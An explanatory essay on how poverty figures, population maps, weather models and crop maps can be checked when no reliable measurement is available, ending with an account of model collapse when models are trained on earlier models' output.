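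In 2022, two estimates for the missing years appeared a day apart. Both used a poverty line of $1.90 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The World Bank economists Sutirtha Sinha Roy and Roy van der Weide estimated that 10.2 percent of Indians were poor in 2019, down from 22.5 percent in 2011–12. Surjit Bhalla, India's representative at the International Monetary Fund, and two co-authors put the rate just before the pandemic at 0.8 percent, or 1.9 percent when they defined consumption in a way comparable to the World Bank economists' definition. In India, the difference between 10.2 and 1.9 percent is more than 100 million people.

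Bhalla and colleagues started from the households in the 2011–12 survey and scaled up their consumption by its growth in the national accounts, the statistics behind GDP. In simplified form,

consumption in 2019 = consumption in 2011–12 × (1 + λg)

where g is the growth in the national accounts and λ is the share of it that reaches the households in surveys. They set λ to 1 and then added the value of subsidised food. Other World Bank research suggests that λ is about 0.67 for India. To see how much this matters, suppose that g is 50 percent. A person who consumed $1.35 a day in 2011–12 would reach $2.03 with λ = 1 and escape poverty, but would reach only $1.80 with λ = 0.67 and stay poor.

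The choice of λ = 1 had some support, because the surveys and national accounts had grown at similar rates before 2011. But that similarity depended on a disputed revision by a government think tank, which lowered the growth figures for earlier years by more than a percentage point a year. Under the original figures, the surveys had grown more slowly than the national accounts.

Sinha Roy and van der Weide used a private survey that interviews about 170,000 households three times a year. It had too few of the poorest and richest households, so they reweighted it to match official surveys of health and employment. It also asked about consumption differently. Sinha Roy and Van der Weide (2024), in *Estimating poverty for India after 2011 using private-sector survey data*, describe the relationship as

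log y_private = a + b log y_official + σe

where y_private is what a household reports in the private survey, y_official is what it would have reported in the official one, and e is random noise. They estimated a, b and σ, then worked backwards from the private answers to the official equivalent.

Reweighting works only if the poor households that the survey missed resemble the ones it reached. Jean Drèze and Anmol Somanchi questioned this by deleting poor households from an official employment survey and checking how well reweighting corrected for their absence. Sinha Roy and van der Weide reply that the result depends on why households are missing, which nobody knows for the private survey. They also note that their poverty estimates fell fastest when rural wages grew fastest, though the comparison covers only a few years.

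The 10.2 percent estimate is the more credible of the two because it drew on a private survey. If poor families had cut their spending in 2019 while the national total grew, the survey's interviewers could have recorded the cut, whereas scaling up household spending from 2011–12 would have shown those families getting richer. But only a comparable official survey could have tested the estimate.

The 2022–23 survey was not comparable with earlier rounds, in which interviewers had usually asked what a household consumed in the last 30 days. Now they asked about the last seven days for items such as milk, vegetables and meat, and about the last year for clothing, durable goods and some other items. People remember a week's food better than a month's, so they report more of it. Statisticians had tried both sets of questions on separate samples in 2011–12, and the new ones raised measured spending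 by 12 percent in the countryside and 10 percent in towns. According to Data For India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India*, switching to the new questions alone lowers the extreme poverty rate for 2011–12 from 23 to 16 percent.

That experiment lets analysts allow for the new recall periods, but the statistical office changed other things too. Gaurav Datt, an economist at Monash University, lists them in The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* (2025). The questionnaire grew from 347 items to 405, interviewers visited three times instead of once, and computers replaced paper. Longer lists and extra visits tend to raise reported consumption, while computers may lower it. The office also changed how it chose households, possibly in favour of richer ones. It did not run the old and new surveys side by side, so nobody can tell how large the combined effect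 of these changes is.

The World Bank also raised its poverty line in June 2025, from $2.15 a day to $3.00, using newer price comparisons between countries. India's official line, named after the Tendulkar Committee, dates from 2011–12. A later line from the Rangarajan Committee suits the new recall periods better, but the government never formally adopted it. Himanshu, Lanjouw and Schirmer (2025) show how much depends on such choices in *Has Poverty Decline in India Faltered Since 2011/12?* The table adds the World Bank's figures to theirs.

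| Method | Poor in 2011–12 | Poor in 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, $3.00 line | 27.1% | 5.3% |
| Rangarajan line, ordinary consumer price index | 29.6% | 7.2% |
| Rangarajan line, price index designed for poverty comparisons | 30% | 12% |
| Tendulkar line, price index designed for poverty comparisons | 22% | 10% |
| Tendulkar line, consumption imputed into the new consumption survey | 22% | 10–13% |
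| Tendulkar line, consumption imputed into employment surveys | 22% | 16–18% |

The two Rangarajan rows use the same survey and the same poverty line, and differ only in how they adjust for inflation. Across all the studies Datt collected, the poverty rate for 2022–23 ranges from 2.4 to 26.4 percent. None of these figures can show who was right about 2019. The World Bank's 5.3 percent does not confirm Bhalla's low estimate, because it comes from different survey questions, a different poverty line and a post-pandemic year.

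The last two rows are model estimates. Even after official measurement returned, Himanshu and colleagues distrusted the new answers about consumption enough to set them aside. They instead used the 2011–12 data to fit a model that predicts consumption from household characteristics, and applied it to the households of 2022–23. The version based on employment surveys could also use wages and jobs as covariates.

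The method used by Himanshu and colleagues assumes that a household with given characteristics consumes as much in 2022–23 as a similar one did in 2011–12. A change in that relationship, known as drift, would make the predictions wrong. For example, if schooling began to raise incomes by more than it used to, the model would miss some of the gain and overstate poverty. They tested the assumption on the fully comparable 2004–05 and 2011–12 surveys, and their estimate came close to the measured fall in poverty. This is good evidence, but the test covered seven years without a pandemic, while the 2022–23 predictions span eleven years that included one.

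The new survey also changed the poverty estimates for earlier years. To get a consistent series, the World Bank converted six surveys going back to 1977–78 to the new recall periods, using ratios from 2011–12. Datt calls the assumption that those ratios held for more than 30 years "nothing short of heroic". In the converted series, poverty hardly changed between 1983 and 2005, contrary to nearly all earlier estimates. Datt and the researchers he criticises agree that poverty has fallen since 2011–12, but disagree about how much.

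### What made correction possible

BLS surveyed five panels of homes on schedule between November 2025 and March 2026, but the error in the rent index did not shrink. Each panel supplied an accurate change, which the bureau applied to a level that was already too low. The error disappeared only when BLS collected the rents of the missed homes again. Bhalla's method for India has the same weakness because it adds years of growth to a level from 2011–12. Even accurate growth figures can't correct an error in the starting level, and any error in the growth rate accumulates until somebody measures the level again.

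The new measurement also has to be comparable with the old one. BLS asked about the same homes in the same way, so it could attribute the difference in rents to the passage of time. India measured consumption again, but the difference between its two surveys reflects changes in both living standards and the questionnaire. Datt proposes a bridge survey, in which interviewers use the old method on one random sample and the new method on another. The gap between the two results would show how much the new method adds to measured consumption. That would make 2011–12 and 2022–23 easier to compare, though it could not recover the poverty rate of 2019.

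Papua New Guinea's census counted people in small areas, which is also what the model had predicted, so it can help locate the model's error as well as correct the national total. If the statistical office matched the two sets of areas, it could compare the census with the bednet records where those exist and with the model's predictions elsewhere. If the bednet records were about 25 percent too high after allowing for growth, the error probably came from those records, which the model used as training labels. If the records were roughly right and only the predictions were too high, the error came from how the model extended the records to the other half of the country. A recount of a random sample of areas soon after the census would have shown how many people the enumerators missed.

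## How can estimates be checked when no reliable measurement is left?

Papua New Guinea eventually held a census, which showed that its modelled population was wrong. Many other places are unlikely to have a census or survey for years. To check an estimate there, researchers have to find another record of the same quantity and persuade people that the record is right.

### Population maps and flooded valleys

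A global population map divides the world into small squares and estimates how many people live in each. Its makers usually start with census counts for whole districts and use data on buildings and night-time light, among other things, to divide each count among the squares. A census is a poor test of such a map because the map's totals come from censuses.

*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) checks population datasets against independent counts of people resettled for dams. Before a government floods a valley, it has to move the residents, and national dam authorities report the number to an international register. The register lists about 62,000 dams, but only 2,699 entries give a resettlement figure. The researchers excluded very small reservoirs, older dams and places as dense as a city, which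 left 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, 203 of them in China.

For each reservoir they took population maps from five to nine years before the dam's completion, laid the reservoir's outline over them and added up the people inside. The Na Hang reservoir in northern Vietnam, for example, dates from 2008 and displaced 4,000 people, so they compared that number with maps for 2000. The outlines mostly came from satellite images and were on average 18.8 percent smaller than the reported reservoirs, so the researchers multiplied each total by 1/(1 − 0.188) = 1.23. They then calculated

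bias = (Σ predicted − Σ reported) / Σ reported

The bias was −53 percent for WorldPop's map, −65 percent for GWP, −67 percent for GRUMP, −68 percent for LandScan and −84 percent for GHS-POP, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre produces. These figures are not strictly comparable, because WorldPop, GWP and LandScan have no maps from before 2000 and cover only 63 of the reservoirs. In each of the 33 places that all five maps cover, GHS-POP gave the lowest number.

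All five maps undercounted people, so Láng-Ritter and colleagues thought the main cause was probably the census data that all the maps use. They asked whether the United Nations' figure of about eight billion might miss a significant part of the world's population.

In a reply posted in December 2025, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who include makers of several of the maps, argue that the maps include these people but put them in the wrong place. The models treat lakes as fixed, so a map of the year 2000 may use a later water layer that already shows the reservoir. The model will then place the valley's residents in dry squares nearby. The models also have no record of houses that have since been demolished or flooded.

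A hypothetical district shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. It has 10,000 people, and 4,000 of them live in a valley that a dam will flood.

| | Valley | Rest of district | Whole district |
|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Map, if the census was complete but the model moved half the valley's people | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Map, if the census missed half of everyone | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

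Both maps underestimate the valley's population by 50 percent. They give different estimates for the rest of the district, but the resettlement records cover only the area below the waterline, so they can't be used to check those estimates.

Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, a separate comment on the study, also point out that the comparison can't separate errors in the census from errors in the mapping. They then test the claim of a general undercount by applying WorldPop's bias, about −80 percent for 2000 and −32 percent for 2010, to the 3.24 billion rural residents in official figures for 2010. This gives between 1 and 2.6 billion uncounted people. But the bias is a share of the true number, not the official one, so the correct totals are even less plausible. If 3.24 billion were 32 percent too low, the true rural population would be 3.24/0.68 = 4.8 billion.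 If it were 80 percent too low, the true number would be 16 billion, twice the population of the world, so the discrepancy found at the dams can't have occurred everywhere.

Dams also flood unusual places. In hilly country, people often live on the valley floor. GWP spreads each census count evenly over its area without using buildings or lights, so it can put too many people on the slopes and too few in the valley.

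The resettlement figures also have errors. The Brombachsee, a German reservoir, took almost 30 years to complete, and the authorities bought up the settlements early on. The residents had gone by ten years before completion, so a map that correctly showed an empty valley would be marked wrong. Láng-Ritter and colleagues repeated their analysis with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion and got similar results, but even those maps are too late for the Brombachsee. Dam authorities may also under-report resettlement to play down the harm, in which case the maps missed even more people than the study found.

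Koebe and colleagues raise a weaker objection about another German dam, the Rothsee. Only about 13 people still lived on the site, so a map that shows seven looks very wrong in percentage terms. This matters for the study's result for Germany, which is based on three dams, but it hardly affects the overall bias, which is calculated by adding up people across all the dams before dividing.

The Chinese reservoirs affect the results more. Without them, GRUMP's bias shrinks from −67 to −12 percent, while WorldPop's grows from −53 to −71 percent. Láng-Ritter and colleagues recommend WorldPop for global work because it had the smallest bias, but it ranks first only when the Chinese reservoirs are included.

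According to WorldPop, the differences between datasets largely disappear once the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This is good evidence that the maps disagree about where people live rather than how many there are, but weak evidence that the number is right, because the maps rely on the same censuses. The reply's estimate that less than 2 percent of the world's rural people are misplaced because of reservoirs also doesn't test whether rural censuses count everyone.

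The dispute is almost entirely about the benchmark. Láng-Ritter and colleagues have shown that older maps put far too few people in valleys that were about to flood. Anyone who used those maps to plan a clinic or a flood warning there would have planned for too few people, whether the maps had left the residents out or placed them elsewhere. Their critics have shown that this finding doesn't extend to national totals. Neither side has measured how many villagers the censuses missed.

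Misplacement also occurs away from dams. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) found that the population map GHS-POP puts too many people in the centres of Mexican cities and too few on the outskirts.

Two further tests could narrow the disagreement. Uhl and colleagues point out that if old water layers are the cause, some maps should also show people living on reservoirs that have already filled. Láng-Ritter and colleagues suggest using data on resettlement from surface mines, where a water layer can't be the cause, although demolished houses still could be.

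### What a held-out test can miss

Most modellers have no dam records and test their maps on survey data they kept out of training. This test can't detect a mistake present in all the data, such as the possible overcounting by Papua New Guinea's bednet teams.

Algama and colleagues kept each of Sri Lanka's larger divisions wholly in the training data or wholly in the test data, so that a model could not learn from one part of a division and be tested on another. A test division may still border a training division and resemble it, which makes the test easier. That is reasonable for a model that will fill a few gaps between surveyed villages, but a model that will cover an unsurveyed province needs a harder test.

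Survey figures for small areas are also very noisy. *Multidimensional Poverty Mapping for Small Areas* (2025) compares survey and modelled poverty rates for 26 areas of Uva, a province of Sri Lanka. The survey rates run from 0 to about 88 percent, and the modelled ones from 43 to about 67 percent. Sampling noise spreads the survey rates out and shrinkage pulls the modelled ones together, so the true spread is probably somewhere in between, but the survey can't show where.

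The effect of noise on a model's score is easy to calculate. Write the survey figure as s = y + e, where y is the true poverty rate and e is sampling error unrelated to the truth or the model. If R-squared is the squared correlation, then

R² against the survey = R² against the truth × Var(y) / (Var(y) + Var(e))

Suppose true poverty rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across areas, and each area's sample has 32 households. If about half of them are poor, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 8.8 points. True differences between areas then account for 225/(225 + 78) = 0.74 of the variance in the survey estimates. Checked against those estimates, a perfect map would have an R-squared of only 0.74, and a map with a true R-squared of 0.6 would have one of 0.45.

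Noise in the survey figures used to check a model makes a good model look worse than it is, and can make a bad one look better. If modellers score their estimates against the same figures they used to fit the model, a model that copies those figures, including their noise, will score highest. The World Bank economists who tested poverty maps in Mexico avoided both problems by treating a very large survey as the truth, but few countries have a survey of that size.

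Often analysts have only one published figure per area and no household records. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) takes up validation in this situation, where a good deal can depend on the choice of model. The US Census Bureau's modelled poverty estimates, for instance, helped allocate more than $14 billion of federal money in 2013. Data thinning splits each figure into two with unrelated errors. In its simplest form, the analyst draws a random number z from a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ as the sampling error, and uses

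s₁ = s + z and s₂ = s − z

Adding a random draw z to a survey estimate, and subtracting the same draw from it, gives two values with errors e + z and e − z, where e is the sampling error. If z has the same variance σ² as e, the covariance of the two errors is Var(e) − Var(z) = σ² − σ² = 0. Suppose the survey puts an area's poverty rate at 40 percent with a standard error of 6 points, and the draw is 5. The analyst fits the model to 45 and tests it against 35, then repeats this with a new draw for each of the other areas. A model that copies the noise in the first set of values does not fit the second set any better as a result.

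Each half is noisier than the original, with a standard deviation of 1.4σ. The method also requires σ, which is hard to estimate from small samples. In Uva, the standard errors of the survey figures range from 0 to about 25 percent. If the interviewers in an area happened to meet no poor households, its estimated poverty rate is zero, and so is its standard error under the textbook formula, √(p(1 − p)/n). The least informative sample then looks the most certain, and thinning it would produce two identical zeros. Thinning also cannot reveal an error that affects the whole survey, because both halves contain it.

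### Fewer surveys to check against

Only new data from outside can reveal that kind of error, and one of the main sources of such data in poor countries has shrunk. From 1984, the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program ran more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries, according to evidence that Abdel Ghany (2026), a researcher at Oxford, gave to a British parliamentary committee. These surveys supplied the labels for many models, including the wealth map by Chi and colleagues. The DHS Program says its US support ended in February 2025. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that the US government cancelled a $236.8 million contract that was meant to run until 2029. Abdel Ghany counts about 60 planned surveys that lost support, 25 of them already in progress.

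In July 2025 the Gates Foundation granted $39 million over 35 months to ICF, the American company that runs the Demographic and Health Surveys, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money kept the archive of past surveys open and is helping to finish interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. The grants come to roughly $15 million a year, while the US government used to spend about $47 million a year on the programme, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* (2025). Host countries and other donors also pay for individual surveys, so the difference overstates the loss somewhat.

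The programme has survived in a smaller form. By May 2026 it had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). But it had stopped training local staff and researching survey methods, and had paused the revision of its core questionnaire. At the end of August it was still looking for donors. The Gates grant ends in June 2028, and a United Nations task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

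Countries that never depended on US money continued their surveys as before. *Lessons from one of the world's largest health surveys* (Ray, 2026) describes recently released results from nearly 679,000 households in India, which has the largest survey in the network. Elsewhere, some governments have found other funding and some have postponed their surveys. Increasingly, therefore, researchers can check a model only in countries with money or a willing donor, and a model that does well there may do worse in other countries.

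International figures depend heavily on these surveys. PRB reports that, for the least developed countries, the surveys provided 57 percent of the data on deaths of children under five and 48 percent of the data on adult deaths in the UN's 2024 population estimates. For 24 countries, they were the only source for the UN's maternal mortality estimates, according to Our World in Data. An agency with a model can keep publishing annual rates for these countries after their last surveys.

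*From Missing Censuses to Smarter Decisions* (2026), WorldPop's account of an October webinar, cites the group's director, Andrew Tatem, as saying that about a third of the world's population went uncounted in the most recent census round. When asked how anyone can trust population estimates without a reliable benchmark, he said that the right test depends on the use, and that his group compares its results with field observations and local knowledge and states the uncertainty. That is sensible, but a district nurse who would notice if a map left out a village of 800 people would be much less likely to notice if it overstated every village's population by 20 percent.

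### When the relationship changes

Drift, the changing relationship that could have distorted India's imputed poverty rates, can make any model trained on an old survey go wrong. In symbols, with y for wealth and x for the covariates,

E(y | x, training year) ≠ E(y | x, year of use).

Suppose modellers use a 2015 survey to predict village wealth on a scale from 0 to 100 from night-time light, and find

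wealth = 20 + 4 × light

A village with a light reading of 2 gets a correct score of 28. Over the next ten years, cheap solar lamps bright enough for a satellite to detect raise the reading to 5. The table compares this village with one that became brighter because its families became richer.

| | Light | True wealth | Predicted wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both villages, 2015 | 2 | 28 | 28 |
| Richer village, 2025 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
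| Village with solar lamps, 2025 | 5 | 28 | 40 |

The two villages look identical from space in 2025, but the model's estimate is correct for one and 12 points too high for the other. If a government pays cash to villages that score below 30, the second village loses its payments because buying lamps raised its estimated score.

If the lamps reach every village, all the predictions are 12 points too high and the map shows an economic boom that never took place. The ranking of villages stays correct, so analysts would miss the error even with a new survey if they checked only its correlation with the predictions. If the lamps reach only some villages, perhaps because a charity hands them out in the poorest ones, the ranking is wrong too.

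The model's published R-squared can't reveal that the relationship between light and wealth has changed, because it was calculated on held-out villages from 2015. Modellers would need a 2025 survey to see that the rule had become wealth = 8 + 4 × light in villages with the new lamps. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a village is brighter because of the lamps or because of economic growth.

Population maps could drift in a similar way. Láng-Ritter and colleagues mention that homes without electricity may look uninhabited in night-light data, so a village could appear to gain residents when it gets power. They found no significant effect of a country's level of electrification on the bias of the two maps that use night light, though national figures may not reflect differences between villages.

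One safeguard is to compare a model with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that nothing has changed since the last survey. In the village with solar lamps, repeating the 2015 score would have given the right answer.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) makes such a comparison for opinion surveys and official statistics. Imam trained a language model on more than 12 million published results for population groups in about 40 European countries. Given the national result for a question, the model predicts how the result for a group, such as women over 65, differs from it. A simpler method, carry-forward, adds the group's last published gap to the new national figure. For example, if 50 percent of a country and 58 percent of its young people agreed with a statement last time, and national agreement is now 56 percent, carry-forward estimates that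 64 percent of young people now agree.

A language model's original training data, unlike a satellite model's, may include the survey results used to test it, so a correct answer could come from memory. Imam therefore included 2,145 group results from surveys conducted after the release of the open model he started from. The table gives the error as the number of answers in every 100 that would have to change to match the real result.

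| Method | Surveys after the base model's release | 278 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| National figure for every group | 5.06 | 5.56 |
| Carry-forward | 4.05 | 5.54 |
| Simple statistical model | 4.96 | 5.09 |
| Imam's language model | 4.58 | 4.49 |

Carry-forward beat the trained model on the later surveys. About 85 percent of those results repeat a question from earlier surveys, so carry-forward could use an actual measurement of the same group's answer to the same question. It had few such measurements for the held-out questions, so it did no better there than the national figure and worse than the trained model.

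The comparison shows that a slightly old measurement of the right thing can be more useful than millions of measurements of other things. It doesn't prove that the trained model suffered from drift, and the gap is only about half a percentage point. Imam founded the company that sells the model, so he had no reason to exaggerate this result. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, did better than carry-forward, with errors between 3.72 and 3.88. But only Imam's base model predates the surveys, so the Claude models may have been trained on the results. All these methods also started from the new national figure, which somebody still had to measure.

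Carrying forward the last measured value gives a wrong estimate when the true value has changed, as happened with American rents in October 2025. If the carried-forward value differs from a model's estimate, an analyst knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one.

When no benchmark exists yet, a producer can at least fix its estimates and the rule for scoring them in advance, so that a later benchmark can test them fairly. Imam's model estimated that the planned closure of a metro section would lead 11.8 percent of affected riders to change their behaviour. Before seeing any outcome data, he recorded a digital fingerprint of the prediction and the scoring rule, so that nobody could alter either one unnoticed. A statistical office could do the same with its estimates for districts that enumerators can't enter, and score them if enumerators can later collect data there.

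## What happens when estimates become the training data for the next model?

Many estimates that nobody can check become training labels for other models. The labels carry the first model's errors, and the second model may average those errors out, copy them or add to them. Weather forecasting and crop mapping show what happens when this is done once. The more alarming predictions are about repeating it many times, and they come mostly from mathematics and small experiments.

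### Weather models trained on a reanalysis

Almost every AI weather model learns at least partly from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 combines more than ten million observations a day with a physical model and covers the whole atmosphere going back decades. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, note that several AI models trained on ERA5 have beaten conventional forecasts on the usual error measures.

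Observations constrain some parts of the ERA5 reanalysis much better than others. According to Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, temperature and pressure readings enter ERA5 directly, although the physical model has more influence where stations are scarce. Rainfall comes from the model's own physics, so they call an AI system that learns rainfall from ERA5 a "model-of-a-model". Among the known errors they list, reanalyses show significant drying in the southern and central Amazon that observational records do not.

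Gupta and colleagues compared the forecasts of seven AI models with readings from 458 Indian weather stations in 2022. Errors in temperature and wind were 15 to 45 percent larger when measured against the stations than against ERA5. Even a perfect model would show some gap, because a station records conditions at one spot and a forecast describes the average over a grid cell many kilometres wide. But the forecasts clearly resembled the models' training data. Six of the seven models generally came closest to ERA5. The exception, Aurora, was trained on sixteen datasets and came closest to the European Centre's operational forecasts.

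Rainfall is better evidence of inherited error. ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from India, yet the forecasts of two models, GraphCast and AIFS, followed ERA5 more closely than Indian rain gauges. These two and a third model, GenCast, also predicted much the same mix of light and heavy rain as ERA5. Compared with the gauges in 2024, they predicted too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. Some errors did not come from ERA5, since GraphCast also predicted less rain than ERA5 did. The gauges can also miss rain because of wind and sparse coverage, which may be why the models' seasonal totals were slightly higher.

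Many benchmarks can't detect errors that models inherit from ERA5 because they treat ERA5 as the right answer. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight AI climate models from six groups. The groups had to train their models on ERA5 for 1979 to 2014, and the organisers scored the results against ERA5, with 2015 to 2024 as test years. They acknowledge that observations poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its climate trends. Scoring against ERA5 is a fair way to compare designs that learned from the same data, but if a trend in ERA5 is false, a model that reproduces it will score better than a model that gets the trend right.

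### A crop map that improved on its labels

The Cropland Data Layer is the US Department of Agriculture's annual crop map. It assigns every 30-metre square of the contiguous United States to one of 254 classes. The department produces the map with a classifier trained on farmers' field reports and satellite images, but researchers often treat it as ground truth. The map is about 85 to 95 percent accurate for major crops and less accurate for rare ones.

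Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, used this layer to train models that separate cultivated from uncultivated land in Maine. The inputs were AlphaEarth embeddings, in which a Google model summarises a year of satellite data for each 10-metre square as 64 numbers. Two people then examined images of 385 random points, without knowing what either map showed, and agreed on a label for each. The layer matched their labels at 91.7 percent of the points, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the layer matched them at 95.3 percent.

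These percentages correspond to 353 and 367 points. The reported p-value of 0.016 is consistent with only the new model being right at 22 points and only the layer being right at 8.

A model can be more accurate than its labels because it does not memorise them one by one. Write each label as

label = truth + b(x) + e

where b(x) is an error that depends on the covariates x, and e is a random error that averages zero whatever the covariates are. Training on enough labels by squared error gives the average label for each x:

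E(label | x) = E(truth | x) + b(x)

The random errors have disappeared, but b(x) remains, and more labels of the same kind will not remove it.

The same holds for yes-or-no labels. Imagine 1,000 potato fields that look alike to the model, and suppose the layer wrongly marks 80 of them, at random, as uncultivated. A classifier that gives similar fields their most common label will mark all 1,000 as cultivated, correcting the 80 errors. But if the 80 mislabeled fields are instead blueberry fields, which look different from potato fields, and the layer labels every blueberry field as scrub, the classifier will learn to do the same.

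Whether the layer's errors behave like random errors for a second model depends on that model's covariates. The layer's classifier would make the same mistakes again from the same images, so a second model with the same covariates could learn to reproduce them. But if the mistakes can't be predicted from the AlphaEarth numbers, they behave like random errors for a model that learns from those numbers.

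The result from Maine is encouraging, but all 385 points lay in one block of land, which the researchers chose to contain as much farmland as possible. Mughees and colleagues conclude only that the model partly smoothed out noise in the labels there. Some of the improvement may reflect the model's finer grid, since a 30-metre square often straddles the edge of a field. The interpreters also worked from images, so their labels and both maps could contain the same mistakes if those were visible only on the ground.

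### Scores against an estimate

Without the interpreters, nobody would have known that the new map was better. If it had been scored against the layer, the 22 points where the map was right and the layer was wrong would have counted as errors.

Scores against an estimate can also be far too high. Say a wealth map m has an R-squared of 0.6 against true wealth y, and a second model trained on the map reaches 0.95 against the map. A reader might take 0.95 as the second model's accuracy. If the map is calibrated, true wealth is y = m + e, with an error e unrelated to m. If e is also unrelated to the second model's predictions z, then Cov(z, y) = Cov(z, m), and

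R²(z, y) = R²(z, m) × R²(m, y) = 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57

where R-squared is the squared correlation. The condition holds if the first model already made the best possible use of every covariate that the second one has. The second model then has no information with which to correct the map, so every departure from it is a loss.

If the condition fails, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.80. These limits come from the rule that, for any three quantities,

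Corr(z, y) = Corr(z, m) × Corr(m, y) ± at most √((1 − R²(z, m)) × (1 − R²(m, y)))

Here that is 0.755 ± 0.141, and squaring the two ends gives the range. At the upper end, the second model's differences from the map bring it closer to the truth, as seems to have happened in Maine. At the lower end, they take it further from the truth, but the score is 0.95 in both cases.

An estimate can inflate a score even when it supplies only some of the labels. In *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10 m resolution*, Robinson, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict where their map of the world's fields was reliable. A 500-metre square counted as positive if it contained a known field. The negatives were squares without a known field where at most two of eight existing cropland maps showed crops. The second model ranked a positive square above a negative one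 82 percent of the time when it used only information about the field map, and 96 percent of the time when it was also given the agreement of the eight cropland maps. But those maps had helped to define the negatives, so the model could partly infer the label from its inputs. Robinson and colleagues call this confirmation bias and released the version that didn't use the cropland maps' agreement.

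A cautious filter on their map can also mislead the next user. In the Arsi highlands of Ethiopia, the full map shows what look like real smallholder fields, but the reliability filter removes all of them because the area does not resemble the places that supplied training data. The researchers warn users about such regions, but anyone who missed the warning and trained a crop model on the filtered map would be training it to label those fields as land without crops.

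### Many generations

Concern about longer chains grew after *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described how models degrade when each learns from the output of the one before, a process the paper named model collapse. Models first lose rare cases and later produce output with very little variety. Three kinds of error can contribute: each generation trains on a finite sample, the model may be too simple for the data, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

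A finite sample is enough to cause collapse. Take the wealth of villages as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A first model estimates both from n villages and then generates n artificial villages. A second model learns only from those, generates n more, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean x̄, and

Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

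The first term on the right averages nσ², and the second averages σ², because the mean of n villages has a variance of σ²/n. Dividing by n gives an expected variance of σ²(1 − 1/n). The next generation starts from this smaller variance and loses the same share again, so after t generations the expected variance is

σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 villages per generation, 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 of the variance is left after 100 generations.

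Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance in every run still falls to zero, because the random changes multiply. If a variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half, the average change is zero, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of it. With 100 villages and 100 generations, the variance in a typical run falls to about 0.36 of its original value, while a few runs with very high variance keep the average across runs at the original value. The mean also drifts, so a collapsed model gives all villages roughly the same wealth, at the wrong level.

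Collapse is slow when samples are large, because the number of generations it takes grows in proportion to the sample size. Rare categories disappear first. Suppose the original sample contains λ fields of some crop. If each generation samples crops at the frequencies found in the last, the chance that the crop still appears after k generations is at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). After ten generations, the chance is at least 99 percent for a crop that started with 50 fields, but the lower bound is only 39 percent for a crop that started with five. Once a crop disappears from the data, it cannot return, because no later model will generate it.

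Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model with 125 million parameters. Each generation wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages, and the next generation trained on those. Without any original text in the training data, the models' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts text less well. When every generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

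In these experiments most or all of the original data vanished after one use. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if people keep the old data and add to them. They analysed a linear regression with d covariates and n data points per generation. Each model predicts labels for the same points, and new noise with variance σ² goes into each label before the next model trains on it. If new data replace the old, the error after t generations is

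t × σ²d / (n − d − 1)

If the data accumulate, it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × σ²d / (n − d − 1)

At generation i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of all the data, so its noise moves the fitted weights 1/i as much as it would alone and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/i² factors over all generations never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Modellers who throw away old data can slow the growth of error by generating more data in each generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses estimating a mean, where the arithmetic is the same, and finds that doubling the sample every generation limits the error to twice the first model's. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

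| Data used by each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch, constant size | 10 | 100 |
| Newest synthetic batch, growing in proportion to the generation number | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Newest synthetic batch, doubling each time | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Original data and all synthetic batches | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Doubling the sample size each generation works only in theory, since the hundredth batch would need about 10³⁰ times as many points as the first. Growth in proportion to the generation number is too slow, because the error still rises without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds the same threshold for the variance of a normal distribution. When each generation replaces the last, the variance survives only if sample sizes grow faster than in proportion to the generation number.

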